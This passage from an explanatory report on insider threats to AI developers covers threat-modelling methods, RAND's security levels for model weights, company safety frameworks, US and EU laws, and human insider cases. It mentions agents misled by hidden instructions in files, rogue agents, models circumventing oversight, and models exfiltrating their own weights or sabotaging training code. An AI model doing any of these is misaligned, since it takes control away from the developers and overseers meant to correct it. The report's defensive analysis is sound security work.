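The threats a team checks for also depend on how it draws the agent. If the team draws the agent as an interactor, like a human colleague, it checks only for spoofing and repudiation. If the team draws it as a process, it checks for all six threats, including tampering with the agent through instructions that an outsider has hidden in a file. Drawing the agent as a process is reasonable because the agent is software, and the team then checks for more threats to the agent than to a human colleague.

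### Attack trees

An attack tree, a method the security writer Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, starts from the harm and needs no boundary. The root of the tree is the attacker's goal, and the branches are ways of reaching it. At an "or" node the attacker needs only one branch to succeed, so the node's cost is that of its cheapest branch. At an "and" node every branch must succeed, so the node's cost is the sum of its branches' costs.

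Suppose the goal is to copy the example company's weights and, using invented figures, that an attacker would have to spend $500,000 to break in over the internet or $100,000 to bribe an engineer. If the company improves its network defences until a break-in costs $2 million, the cheapest attack still costs $100,000, but a tree without the bribe would show a fourfold improvement. If the company instead requires a second person to approve exports, and bribing that person would cost $150,000, the bribery branch becomes an "and" node costing $250,000.

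Hernan and colleagues recommend ready-made trees as prompts, and in their example a tree does reveal an insider. The team is studying sales reports sent over the internet, and a branch about replayed messages leads them to think of Eric, a salesperson who could submit the same sales twice to win a trip to Hawaii. They could find this flaw without suspecting Eric, but a bribe gets into the tree only if the person drawing it is willing to imagine a corrupt colleague.

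### ATT&CK and its insider supplement

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. ATT&CK groups these techniques by the attacker's aim, from reconnaissance and initial access to exfiltration (getting data out) and impact. An insider can skip the early stages because the company has already given her an account and shown her where the files are.

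The catalogue links techniques to the data that would reveal them and to mitigations. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Identifying and Mitigating Threats*, researchers had validated these links for external actors and were checking them for insiders. The Center, which MITRE's foundation set up, expected many or most of the links to hold for both groups.

The check forms part of a separate Insider Threat Knowledge Base. Participating organisations labelled the insiders' actions in their own case files with ATT&CK's terms, proposing new ones where none fitted. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense limited version 1 to technical mechanisms on IT systems. By 2024, according to Sundar (2024), who leads the Center's research, the collection had 47 techniques, 29 sub-techniques and 36 mitigations. It had also gained "observable human indicators", which are measurable attributes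 of the insiders. The Center's *Insider Threat TTP Knowledge Base v2.0.0* (2024) still describes the project's aim as understanding insiders' technical mechanisms.

MITRE's researchers saw a gap and began to fill it with the knowledge base. However, its case files can include only insiders who were caught, so they are unlikely to include an engineer who takes only files she normally uses.

### Controls that standards already list

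Standards seem much less open to the complaint that security practice neglects internal controls. A 1995 handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, has a section on employee sabotage, attributes most computer fraud to insiders, and warns about former employees whose access the organisation does not end promptly. A draft revision, *An Introduction to Information Security*, lists insider threat under its own heading in the contents.

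NIST's main catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, has included separation of duties and least privilege since its first edition in 2005. The present edition, Revision 5, also contains:

- an insider threat programme with a team drawn from several departments
- dual authorisation, which is the two-person rule, with advice to rotate the approvers so that they are less likely to collude
- logging of privileged actions
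- procedures for staff who transfer or leave
- a recommendation that the people who administer access should not also administer the audit records

This list covers most of the role-based threats in the training pipeline. For example, an administrator could not delete his own log entries if somebody else ran the log.

An organisation can still follow the catalogue and omit some of these controls. NIST publishes baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems of low, moderate and high impact. Separation of duties and least privilege are in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one. Dual authorisation is in none of them, so an organisation has it only if it chooses to add it.

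Zero trust, which NIST describes in SP 800-207 (2020), removes the company-wide boundary. In older designs, a computer could reach many systems simply because it was on the office network. Under zero trust, a "policy engine" instead decides on each request using the account, the device and recent behaviour. The intruder who stole the cluster contractor's password would have to pass a new check for each system he tried to enter, but the engineer would pass every check because the policy allows her to read the weights. SP 800-207 also recognises that an administrator could change the engine's rules, and calls for such changes to be logged and audited. It also warns that an attacker might get a software agent to do something the attacker has no permission to do.

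A catalogue of controls need not name any adversary. The National Research Council observed in 1991 that US Defense Department policies on confidentiality listed required controls without itemising the threats behind them, partly because such a list would itself be a risk. An organisation that does the same might have good internal controls but no document that mentions a disloyal employee. Conversely, a product team might hold a two-hour STRIDE session and never open the control catalogue that the compliance department uses. Both gaps come from how people use the documents, since the controls have been in print for decades.

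### Methods written for AI systems

Three widely used documents adapt this work to AI. The 2025 edition of NIST's AI 100-2 classifies attacks on machine-learning systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life when they occur. The capabilities include control over training data, source code or the model itself, all of which the example company's employees have. The document does not separate employees from outsiders, so a poisoned training set belongs to the same class whether a stranger posted the false text on a website or the data engineer added it.

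MITRE ATLAS applies ATT&CK's format to AI systems. It has a separate stage for gaining access to a model, which ranges from sending questions through a public interface to holding the complete model. The researcher completes this stage on her first day at work, when she gets access to the model.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, released a top ten for AI agents in December 2025. One entry covers agents that misuse identities and privileges. Another, "rogue agents", covers those that depart from their intended function or authorised scope. Of the three documents, this one comes closest to treating an AI system as an insider, but it focuses mainly on the agent and gives less attention to the human administrator who can alter the agent's instructions.

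The table compares the methods on the four questions about context, control, harm and intent.

| Method | Context: starting access | Control: who or what checks insiders | Harm | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Inside or outside a trust boundary | Largely left to policies and procedures | Six kinds of threat | Not covered |
| Attack trees | The author decides | Steps that must all succeed | The goal at the root | The author decides |
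| ATT&CK | Usually none | Mitigations validated for outsiders | Theft, disruption and destruction | Hostile |
| Insider knowledge base | An authorised account | 36 mitigations | Misuse of IT systems | Human indicators only |
| SP 800-53 | Any account, including an administrator's | Divided duties, second approvers, an insider programme | Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | Malice and error |
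| SP 800-207 | No trust based on location | A check on each request; audits of rule changes | Unauthorised access | Unusual behaviour as a substitute |
| AI 100-2 | Knowledge of, and control over, model and data | Not covered | Loss of availability, integrity or privacy; misuse of the model | The attacker's goal |
| ATLAS | From public interface to complete model | Limits on access to models and data | Theft, manipulation and disruption of AI systems | Hostile |
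| OWASP's agent list | An agent's tools and permissions | Limits on the agent; human approval | Harmful actions by agents | Hijacked or rogue agents |

The control column has the largest gaps. A team might well use STRIDE and AI 100-2 together on a training pipeline, but neither covers who reviews the administrator.

### White-box attackers

Machine-learning researchers often test a model against a "white-box" attacker, who knows everything about it, including its architecture and weights. The term describes only what the attacker knows, so a white-box attacker is not necessarily an insider.

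A simple white-box attack shows what that knowledge is for. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published the fast gradient sign method in 2014. The attacker takes an input *x*, such as a photograph, and changes it slightly so that the model misclassifies it:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

Here *y* is the correct label, *θ* stands for the model's weights, and *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the error, and *ε* limits the size of the change. An attacker needs *θ* to calculate the gradient exactly, and without it has to estimate the gradient by querying the model many times or use a similar model as a stand-in.

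The formula for this attack is the same whether the attacker is the example company's researcher or a student at home who has downloaded a model with published weights. It does not include whether the attacker can change the training code, needs a colleague's approval to export a file, or sits next to someone who might report or help her. The cluster contractor, by contrast, may know nothing about the model's architecture and so would not count as a white-box attacker, even though he can copy the disk.

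Neumann's *The Challenges of Insider Misuse* (1999), written for a RAND workshop, made some of the missing distinctions. Like Anderson, Neumann put system administrators and other privileged insiders in their own category. He noted that ordinary insiders can easily find collaborators, but privileged ones do not need any. Requiring a second approver may stop an ordinary insider, but a privileged one can perhaps switch off the approval system.

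The white-box assumption is still useful for its original purpose, which AI 100-2 describes as testing a system against a worst-case adversary. A defence that works against someone who knows the weights should also work against an employee who has only that knowledge and sends the model malicious inputs. But the defence stays in place throughout the test, while an employee with access to the code could remove it.

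### Reasons why threat models leave insiders out

Writers on security have proposed several reasons for the neglect of insiders. The evidence for them varies a good deal.

One explanation for the neglect of insiders is that attention moved to network attackers in the 1990s. NIST's 1995 handbook supports this, saying that hackers often received more attention than more common and dangerous threats. It repeats three reasons from the US Justice Department's Computer Crime Unit. Hackers were a newer problem, and employers could not discipline them as they could their own staff. Nobody knew what a hacker wanted, so the possible damage seemed unlimited. Hackers also made people feel vulnerable. If a house painter steals jewellery from a client, the neighbours avoid that painter, but if a burglar takes the same jewellery, the whole street feels at risk.

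The handbook also cites a long-term survey of computer-related losses by the consultant Robert Courtney, which attributed 65% of losses to errors and omissions, 19% to dishonest or disgruntled employees, and less than 3% to outsiders. Neumann found in 1999 that commercial intrusion-detection tools were aimed mainly at people breaking in, so products seem to have reflected the attention given to outsiders. There is therefore good evidence that attention did not match losses in the 1990s, but the three explanations come from a letter by one official. Courtney's figures also predate most commercial use of the internet and cannot show that today's threat models neglect insiders.

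Another proposed reason is that staff draw the trust boundary around themselves. The published examples fit this, and Shostack reports that Microsoft's development teams usually modelled their own features. None of these works tested whether the teams were reluctant to suspect themselves or one another, so that remains conjecture. Shostack calls modelling people an open problem and supposes that most practitioners at Microsoft had received at most two hours of training in recent years. An inexperienced team might omit insiders simply because the diagram does not prompt it to include them.

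A better-documented explanation is that Microsoft sells the same software to a vast range of customers and cannot vet their administrators. Shostack notes that makers of such software find it hard to estimate attackers' motives. In its criteria for issuing Windows security updates, Microsoft counts administrators as part of the trusted base, so an administrator who takes control of the operating system's core has not crossed a security boundary. A Microsoft document on classifying vulnerabilities states that administrator scenarios "do not have security concerns by definition".

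This rule may have influenced STRIDE itself. Shostack writes that the table of threats for each element came from analysing reported vulnerabilities and focuses on problems for which Microsoft issues updates. If Microsoft already excluded administrators at that time, its records would have contained few cases of rogue administrators. This is an inference, since Microsoft first published the Windows criteria in 2018, ten years after Shostack's paper.

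Unlike a software vendor, an AI company employs the people who administer its cluster and can divide their duties. If it adopts a vendor's method unchanged, it leaves out its administrators for a reason that does not apply to it. Microsoft has also changed its position somewhat. In May 2026 it added a section on keys and credentials to the Windows criteria, whose goals include preventing even an "admin-level attacker" from exporting certain protected keys in readable form.

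Secrecy is a third possible reason that threat models leave out insiders. NIST's handbook says that many computer losses are never discovered and that others are "swept under the carpet" to avoid bad publicity, but this remark covers all computer losses, not only those that insiders caused. It is plausible that engineers who never hear of insider cases leave them out of their models, though the handbook does not make that connection.

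Cost is a better-supported explanation. Neumann explains that a company can install a tool for known outside attacks fairly quickly, because the same attacks work against many customers. Insider misuse depends on what each job permits, so somebody has to study the organisation, write rules for it, set the statistical thresholds and interpret the results. The National Research Council reported that managers commonly justified going without controls by saying that they could not afford them and stay competitive, had never had any trouble, or had bought a product that came without them. The Council conceded that, judging by reported losses, these attitudes were "not unjustified". But reported losses are a poor basis for that judgement if organisations conceal many of them.

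There is less evidence that monitoring is neglected because colleagues dislike it. Neumann discusses recording keystrokes "in environments in which monitoring key strokes is not considered intrusive", which implies that some people object. He does not say that their objections changed anyone's threat model.

### The objection that "insider threat" is too broad

Rich Mogull, a security analyst, argues in Dark Reading's *It's Time to Dump The 'Insider Threat'* that the term "insider threat" does harm. He says the term combines four problems: rogue employees, accidental disclosures, risky business processes, and outside attackers who have already got in. A rogue employee may carry data out on a USB stick or send it by private email. An outside attacker who has got in is likely to have more technical skill and may leave signs of searching, as Stolfo also expected of masqueraders. A company might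 block USB storage to stop the employee and monitor outgoing network traffic to detect the attacker. Mogull admits that he has no numbers for these patterns and relies on what practitioners tell him.

A threat model that covers insiders with the single line "insider threat: staff training" would do almost nothing about an administrator who can delete the log entries that record his own actions.

Neumann had already given a reason to keep the term. Like Bishop and colleagues, he accepted that an outsider who breaks in effectively becomes an insider, but he still thought insider threats worth considering separately, because better authentication reduces many outside threats and leaves most inside ones unchanged. He wrote that insider risks may be much more serious than outside ones in a system with good external security. A company that lists only Mogull's four problems might deal with the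 intruder, see its total risk fall, and not notice that most of the remaining risk comes from its own staff.

The two positions are compatible if "insider" is a heading with separate entries under it. For the example company's weights, the entries might be a researcher who sells a copy, an engineer who uploads one to the wrong place, an intruder using the contractor's password, and an agent that exports the file while running a permitted task. The agent does not fit neatly into any of Mogull's groups. It may be following an outsider's hidden instructions, making a mistake, or pursuing something nobody intended, and the company may have to choose a control without knowing which.

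## What AI developers and AI laws say about insiders

General threat-modelling methods leave an AI company to decide how much to worry about its own staff. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from an American non-profit research organisation, gives more specific guidance. It ranks the attackers who might steal a model and lists the defences each rank calls for. The report treats insiders as a serious danger, but it puts most of the measures against them at the third of its five levels or above.

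### RAND's attackers

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. It identified 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to an armed break-in. It then sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC), according to what they could spend on a single operation:

- OC1 is one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000.
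- OC2 is one capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000.
- OC3 is ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million.
- OC4 is 100 people with a year, up to $10 million and the help of a state.
- OC5 is 1,000 people with several years, up to $1 billion and techniques years ahead of public knowledge.

Insiders do not fit this scale because their access can far exceed their other resources. A disgruntled researcher has little money and perhaps no hacking skill, but she starts with access that an OC4 team might need a year to get. RAND put insiders in OC3 with criminal syndicates, explaining that defending against either takes a similar investment, though the measures only partly overlap.

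The experts also estimated how likely each kind of attack was to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. They gave amateurs and lone professionals at most a 20% chance of succeeding by bribing an employee or otherwise winning their cooperation, OC3 and OC4 attackers 60–80%, and OC5 attackers more than 80%. These figures are rough averages, and the experts' views on attacks through people varied widely, but they generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

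### Insider measures at each security level

Each of RAND's security levels (SLs) is the protection that would probably stop attackers in the category with the same number. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 also has everything in SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures against insiders that enter here |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Least privilege; a log of which account opened the weights |
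| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Logs that nobody can edit; a search for stray copies of the weights |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | An insider threat programme; background checks; two approvers for sensitive code; no direct reading of the weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Government-style vetting; occasional integrity tests; a waiting period before code changes |
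| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works with the system alone; protection for staff who might be threatened |

The first two levels include several internal controls, but RAND says that the threat model for SL2 leaves out insiders, which are "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level". RAND generally advises companies to finish one level before investing in the next, although it allows a company in a hurry to begin the slower measures early. A company that follows the general advice will defend itself against professional hackers before it starts an insider programme. People who read a company's announcement that it has reached SL2, but not RAND's report, may not realise that the threat model excludes the company's own staff.

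At SL3, RAND deals with the engineer who may read the weights for her work and could therefore steal them. It takes away her ability to read them directly, and offers three ways for her to keep working:

1. She uses a service that the security team has checked, which might accept only text and return only the model's answers.
2. She runs any code she likes on a machine that holds the weights, but the machine limits how much data can leave it.
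3. She works freely in a room with no network connection, and guards make sure that no storage device enters or leaves.

The output limit in the second option slows a thief down. RAND suggests that each approved researcher might take out 1 gigabyte a month, with a hard cap of, for example, 50 accounts. At that rate, one researcher would take about 83 years to copy a 1-terabyte model. But RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file, because a compressed or partial copy may still work well. One researcher would then need about eight years, five researchers 20 months, and someone who controls all 50 accounts two months. Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but an intruder might take over many of their accounts. Another of RAND's examples is much stricter, limiting total output to 1% of the weights a year, which for this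 model would be 10 gigabytes for everyone combined.

RAND's SL3 benchmark also limits how many people have each kind of access. Up to 100 people may use the output-limited machines, up to 50 may use the isolated room, and up to 20 may copy the weights. Some experts insisted that weights could not be secure if more than a few dozen people could reach them, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impossible.

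Two measures at SL4 address weaknesses in the two-person rule. Changes to the code that guards the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so an intruder who has taken over several employees' computers cannot propose and approve a change overnight. People with direct access to the weights also go through a programme like the one the United States uses for staff who handle nuclear weapons. At SL5, even authorised staff must have a trusted colleague present. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

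RAND studied only the theft of weights and did not cover insiders who add false examples to the training data. The insiders it describes are people, so its security levels barely cover the example company's AI agent, although an output limit would slow an agent as much as a person.

### Protecting research ideas as well as weights

RAND has since extended the framework without replacing it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the five levels to the techniques and know-how that make AI models better or cheaper to train. An engineer can memorize such an idea or pass it on in a short conversation, so limiting the data that leaves the network does not stop her from leaking it.

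The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it. The third level adds an insider threat programme, as it does for weights, and a formal classification of information, which the benchmark for weights does not list. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added six routes of attack to the earlier list, including former employees and drawing information out of someone in conversation. Their experts rated former employees as a feasible route even for OC1 amateurs. An amateur probably cannot bribe an engineer to copy the weights, but may well be able to get a talkative former employee to explain a training method.

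Internal AI tools can undo the separation. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase might show an engineer material from a project she has no permission to open. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the engineer may not know that the material is confidential.

The two highest levels would considerably change daily life at a research company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication, some of which might take years to prepare and need government support. They leave each company to decide which ideas deserve this protection. They note that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas. Because the levels first address insiders at level 3, such a company would have a strong insider programme for its weights but might have almost none for its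 research.

### What the companies commit to

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out the protections they will apply as their models become more capable. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) identify two main dangers when developers use their models internally: the model may misbehave on its own initiative, or people with privileged access may misuse or steal it. They find both dangers reflected in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

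OpenAI's wording is the broadest. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to withstand "both malicious actors (either internal or external) and model misalignment risks", which covers engineers, intruders and AI agents. OpenAI also commits to extra safeguards during development for any model that reaches, or that it expects to reach, its "Critical" capability level, whether or not it releases the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on the security of internal models, describes this as a welcome exception among such policies but says the details of the extra measures are vague or missing. The commitment could also miss a model that is more dangerous than anything OpenAI has released but falls short of Critical, or one that reaches Critical but never undergoes the tests that would show it.

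Google DeepMind's framework is narrower on this point. Delaney and colleagues cite its "illustrative" mitigations for important internal uses in which a model might undermine human control. These examples show what the company has in mind but do not commit it to adopting them.

Anthropic has been the most explicit about which insiders its protections do not cover. In May 2025 it activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that might help people with basic technical training make weapons, such as biological ones. Shortly before, it had amended the standard's security requirements to exclude state-compromised insiders, whom a government has recruited or coerced, and "sophisticated insiders", who have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. Anthropic argued that the dangers ASL-3 addresses depend little on theft of the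 weights.

"Sophisticated" here describes a person's access, not their skill. At the example company, the term would probably include the engineer who evaluates the model, the cluster's administrator and the contractor who maintains the machines. The standard would then exclude the insiders who could steal the weights most easily, while still covering the web designers, who would find it hardest.

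Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Delaney and colleagues report that the new version includes a threshold for "high-stakes sabotage opportunities", which concerns AI systems that sabotage work inside the company. The policy therefore covers one kind of insider, but it does not answer the question about the engineer. Anthropic's practice may be ahead of its 2025 standard in this respect. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the company's February 2026 risk report describes a rule that only approved programs may run and limits on how much data can leave its network. A limit on outgoing data hinders the engineer, the contractor and an AI agent alike, because it applies to every sender. The essay counts both controls as progress towards SL4, although RAND would enforce the limit in hardware and Anthropic enforces it in the network. It adds that Anthropic's own security roadmap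 "lays bare the gap" between the company's current security and its aims for the coming year.

### For and against leaving insiders out

The best argument for an exclusion like Anthropic's is probably that removing it would disrupt useful work. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows, including popular software for finding bugs and for studying how models work internally, give users full access to the weights. A company that adopted SL3 in full would have to rebuild or abandon those tools, some of which are used for safety research. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls for much stronger security but also warns that proposals which ignore the burden on staff will lead to more inertia. It suggests surveying employees before changing how they work.

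Speed also matters, because a company that spends a year dividing up its research staff may fall behind a rival that does not, and that rival may be less careful with a more capable model. This argument is reasonable, but any company can use it to put off any control, and it is hard for outsiders to check.

The National Research Council accepted in 1991 that managers must choose which threats to resist. It is also useful for a company to name the insiders it has left out, because others can then judge that choice. OpenAI's sentence about malicious actors, internal or external, leaves nobody out, but a reader cannot tell from it whether an engineer with access to the weights could steal them. Anthropic's narrower statement is more informative because it implies that Anthropic does not promise its standard will stop her.

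However, it is difficult to exclude insiders from a threat model without also weakening the defence against outsiders. RAND notes that reducing the risk from insiders also reduces the risk from attackers who masquerade as them. Suppose a criminal gang takes over the laptop of an engineer who works with the weights. ASL-3 is supposed to stop the gang but need not stop the engineer. Both are using the same account on the same machine, so the company would need to distinguish them quickly. James Anderson showed in 1980 that unusual activity can sometimes reveal a masquerader, but a patient gang could copy the engineer's habits.

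Anthropic's argument that theft matters little to these dangers also depends on the model's capabilities staying roughly the same. A developer cannot recall stolen weights, and people may later find ways to get more out of them than was possible at the time of the theft. Even if the exclusion was reasonable for one model, it needs to be justified again for the next.

### The warnings from OpenAI's employees

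In November 2026 The Indian Express published a Reuters investigation into how widely OpenAI had shared information among its staff. It followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors charged with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that employees had raised security concerns with the company's leaders and board, in some cases before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some of those employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

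Their main complaint was about access. OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, and anyone who could open it could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job. The repository's size and disorder may once have protected it, because a thief had to know where to look, but an AI agent can now do the searching. The five people also said that OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, where a motivated person could still find important information. Three people said that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models.

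OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository doesn't contain model weights or critical model details. It also said it has restricted access to sensitive research and now reviews its internal tools regularly. One source told Reuters that in August an executive had moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure.

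Both accounts may be accurate, since the company was mainly defending its protection of weights and the employees were mainly worried about research. A shared repository is convenient, but it is the opposite of the separation that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend for ideas. The employees' account comes from a few unnamed people and partly describes the past, so it doesn't show how open OpenAI's systems are today.

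It has some independent support, however. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers used a model from Anthropic to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. From there they reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. The researchers were outsiders, but they could reach so much because the employees whose accounts they used had broad access.

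Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, blamed competition. He wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, the companies knew of the danger from insiders and accepted it, although governments and the public, who might bear much of the harm from a stolen model, had no say. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, a level designed to stop insiders, but it offers no audit to support the estimate. An SL3 company is also supposed to hold its suppliers to its own security standard, but the essay mentions that in April 2026 unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access given to a contractor.

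### Duties under American law

Voluntary frameworks leave much to the companies, but two state laws also apply to developers of the most capable models: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to Delaney and colleagues, the two laws have substantially identical text.

Under both laws a developer must write and publish a framework, with redactions where necessary. The framework must explain how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company, the developer must review whether its protections are adequate. It must also report on the risks of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable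 schedule.

These provisions treat the company's own model as a possible source of harm from within. SB 53 also covers human insiders, by requiring the framework to cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties".

But the laws mostly require developers to describe their measures in a plan. Delaney and colleagues point out that a developer must then follow its own plan, but that neither law sets a minimum standard for it. Such a standard might, for example, prohibit any employee from acting alone to export the weights of a model above a certain capability.

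Under a duty to describe, one company might promise in its published framework that two people will approve every export of weights. If an engineer then exports a copy with only one approval, the company has broken its own plan. Another company might promise "appropriate internal controls" and let any engineer export the weights as long as the system logs it. Its weights are less safe, but it would be hard to show that it had broken its plan. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the first company to write less.

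Requiring companies to describe their insider controls still has some value. Employees can compare the published plan with what they see at work, others can compare rival companies' plans, and a company that has to explain its controls may find that it lacks them. SB 53 also requires companies to report serious safety incidents, generally within 15 days but within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Delaney and colleagues. Those reports could show regulators where a plan has failed, but only after someone at the company has noticed the failure.

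### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Delaney and colleagues note that the Act does not explicitly state whether internal use counts. A code of practice, written with much input from AI companies, sets out one way to comply with the Act. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way.

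Appendix 4.4 of the code commits signatories to protect against insider threats, including "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". Self-exfiltration is a model copying its own weights out of the company's control. Most American definitions leave open whether an AI system can be an insider threat, but the code establishes that it can for its signatories. If the example company's agent exported the weights or damaged the training code, the company could not claim that its insider programme covered only staff.

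"Protect" is also a stronger verb than "describe". A signatory that described its insider risks well but did nothing about them would not have kept its commitment. It is harder to say how much protection is enough, and a regulator and a company could easily disagree.

Other parts of the code would give a regulator useful information. The code defines the use of a model to include the developer's own use. Signatories must tell the European AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and describe all the security measures they have put in place. The Office would therefore learn that the example company's agent writes training code, a fact that may not appear in any public document.

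| Document | Human insiders | AI systems as insiders | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Unauthorised transfer or modification of unreleased weights | Models that get round oversight during internal use | Describe measures, then follow the plan |
| RAISE Act | Wording substantially the same as SB 53's | Wording substantially the same as SB 53's | Describe measures, then follow the plan |
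| EU code, Appendix 4.4 | Insider threats in general | Self-exfiltration and sabotage by models | Protect against the threat, for companies that sign |

### Whether the controls work

A published framework can be misleading about insiders in either direction. Details of an insider programme might help a malicious employee avoid it, so Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies send that part of their risk reports to regulators in a confidential annex. They consider the part about misbehaving AI systems more suitable for the public. Their template sorts the evidence for both parts by means, motive and opportunity. If companies follow this advice, their public reports will discuss AI systems at length and barely mention their own staff. Readers could then wrongly conclude that the companies had not considered insider threats.

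A detailed and complete plan can also fail in practice. A policy may require two approvals for every export, but someone reading it can't tell that the second approver usually takes four seconds. RAND's levels have a related limit. RAND derived them from expert opinion and describes them as a rough guide, "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Its experts agreed more about which measures belonged at each level than about which measures contribute most to security. A company could therefore adopt everything in SL3 and still not know whether it had stopped an insider or only inconvenienced one.

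In a separate study, RAND looked at how nuclear, chemical and health-care regulators get companies to follow security rules. It identified four necessary elements: capable institutions, security requirements, verification and enforcement. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are weak on requirements because each company largely writes its own, and if those are vague, an inspector can't verify compliance precisely.

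Direct tests would give a regulator better evidence than a longer description of the controls. At SL3, RAND recommends giving employees' credentials, the system's code and a substantial budget to an expert outside team and asking it to steal the weights. The company could also plant a fake copy of the weights and see whether anyone opens it, although RAND reports that many experts consider such traps ineffective. At SL4, a program inside the protected system would keep trying to copy itself out. The results of these tests would show how many attempts succeeded, how far each got, and who noticed.

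## Documented cases of human insiders

Case records show what real insiders did, whereas a planted copy of the weights tests a company's controls against a theft that may never happen. American investigators have systematically collected these records since the early 2000s, mainly from banks and infrastructure, and a few cases now involve AI companies.

### The Secret Service and CERT studies

The US Secret Service, which investigates financial crime, worked with CERT to study incidents between 1996 and 2002 in which a current or former employee or contractor deliberately exceeded or misused their access to a computer system. The researchers found the incidents in Secret Service files and public sources such as court records and news reports. They read the case files and, where they could, interviewed people involved.

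Two of the resulting reports cover different crimes. *Illicit Cyber Activity in the Banking and Finance Sector* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004) covers 23 incidents, mostly fraud and theft. *Computer System Sabotage in Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) covers 49 cases in which the insider set out to do damage.

| | Banking and finance | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
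| Incidents | 23 | 49 |
| Insiders with a technical job | 23% | 86% |
| Insider still had authorised access | 78% | 43% |
| Most common motive | Money (81%) | Revenge (84%) |
| What other people noticed | Somebody else knew at least part of the plan (85%) | The insider had behaved in a worrying way at work (80%) |

Bank insiders typically needed little technical skill, and in 87% of the banking incidents they used simple, legitimate commands. The typical saboteur was a technician with a grievance, and 59% had already left the organisation. Most saboteurs had received administrator or similar privileges when they were hired, and some got back in through shared accounts or colleagues' accounts. Removing access promptly would have hindered many of the saboteurs but few of the bank insiders, who were still doing their jobs.

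The warning signs are less useful than the percentages make them look, because the researchers had no comparison group of ordinary employees. About 92% of the saboteurs acted after a bad event at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute with a manager, but the study doesn't show how common such events were among other employees. Bishop and colleagues acknowledged the same gap in their own list of warning signs. The finding that somebody else often knew of a bank insider's plan is more practical, since it suggests that companies could have learned of many of these crimes from their own staff, if the staff had been willing to report them.

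Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues (2012) later examined 80 cases of fraud in American financial services, 67 of them by insiders. On average, the insiders had worked for their employer for more than five years before they began the fraud, so a background check at hiring would not have found it. Almost 32 months then passed, on average, before anyone detected it. Most insiders acted without an accomplice inside the organisation.

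CERT also built a database of cases, which held more than 700 by 2012, when Cappelli, Moore and Trzeciak published *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats*. The group sorted most of them into sabotage, fraud and theft of intellectual property, because each type involved different people and timing. Those who stole intellectual property were often scientists, engineers or salespeople who took material they had worked on. Many took at least some of it within a month of leaving. CERT therefore advised companies to examine a departing employee's activity for the 30 days before and after they left.

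Like MITRE's case files, these collections include only insiders who were caught, so they probably understate insiders' skill. The finding that most bank insiders used simple commands therefore does not show that simple monitoring would catch most insiders.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding resembles the engineers CERT describes who take work they know. Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019, and the job gave him access to confidential details of the hardware and software in its supercomputing data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. From May 2022 to May 2023 he copied files about these systems to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of chips to train large models. The charges did not concern model weights.

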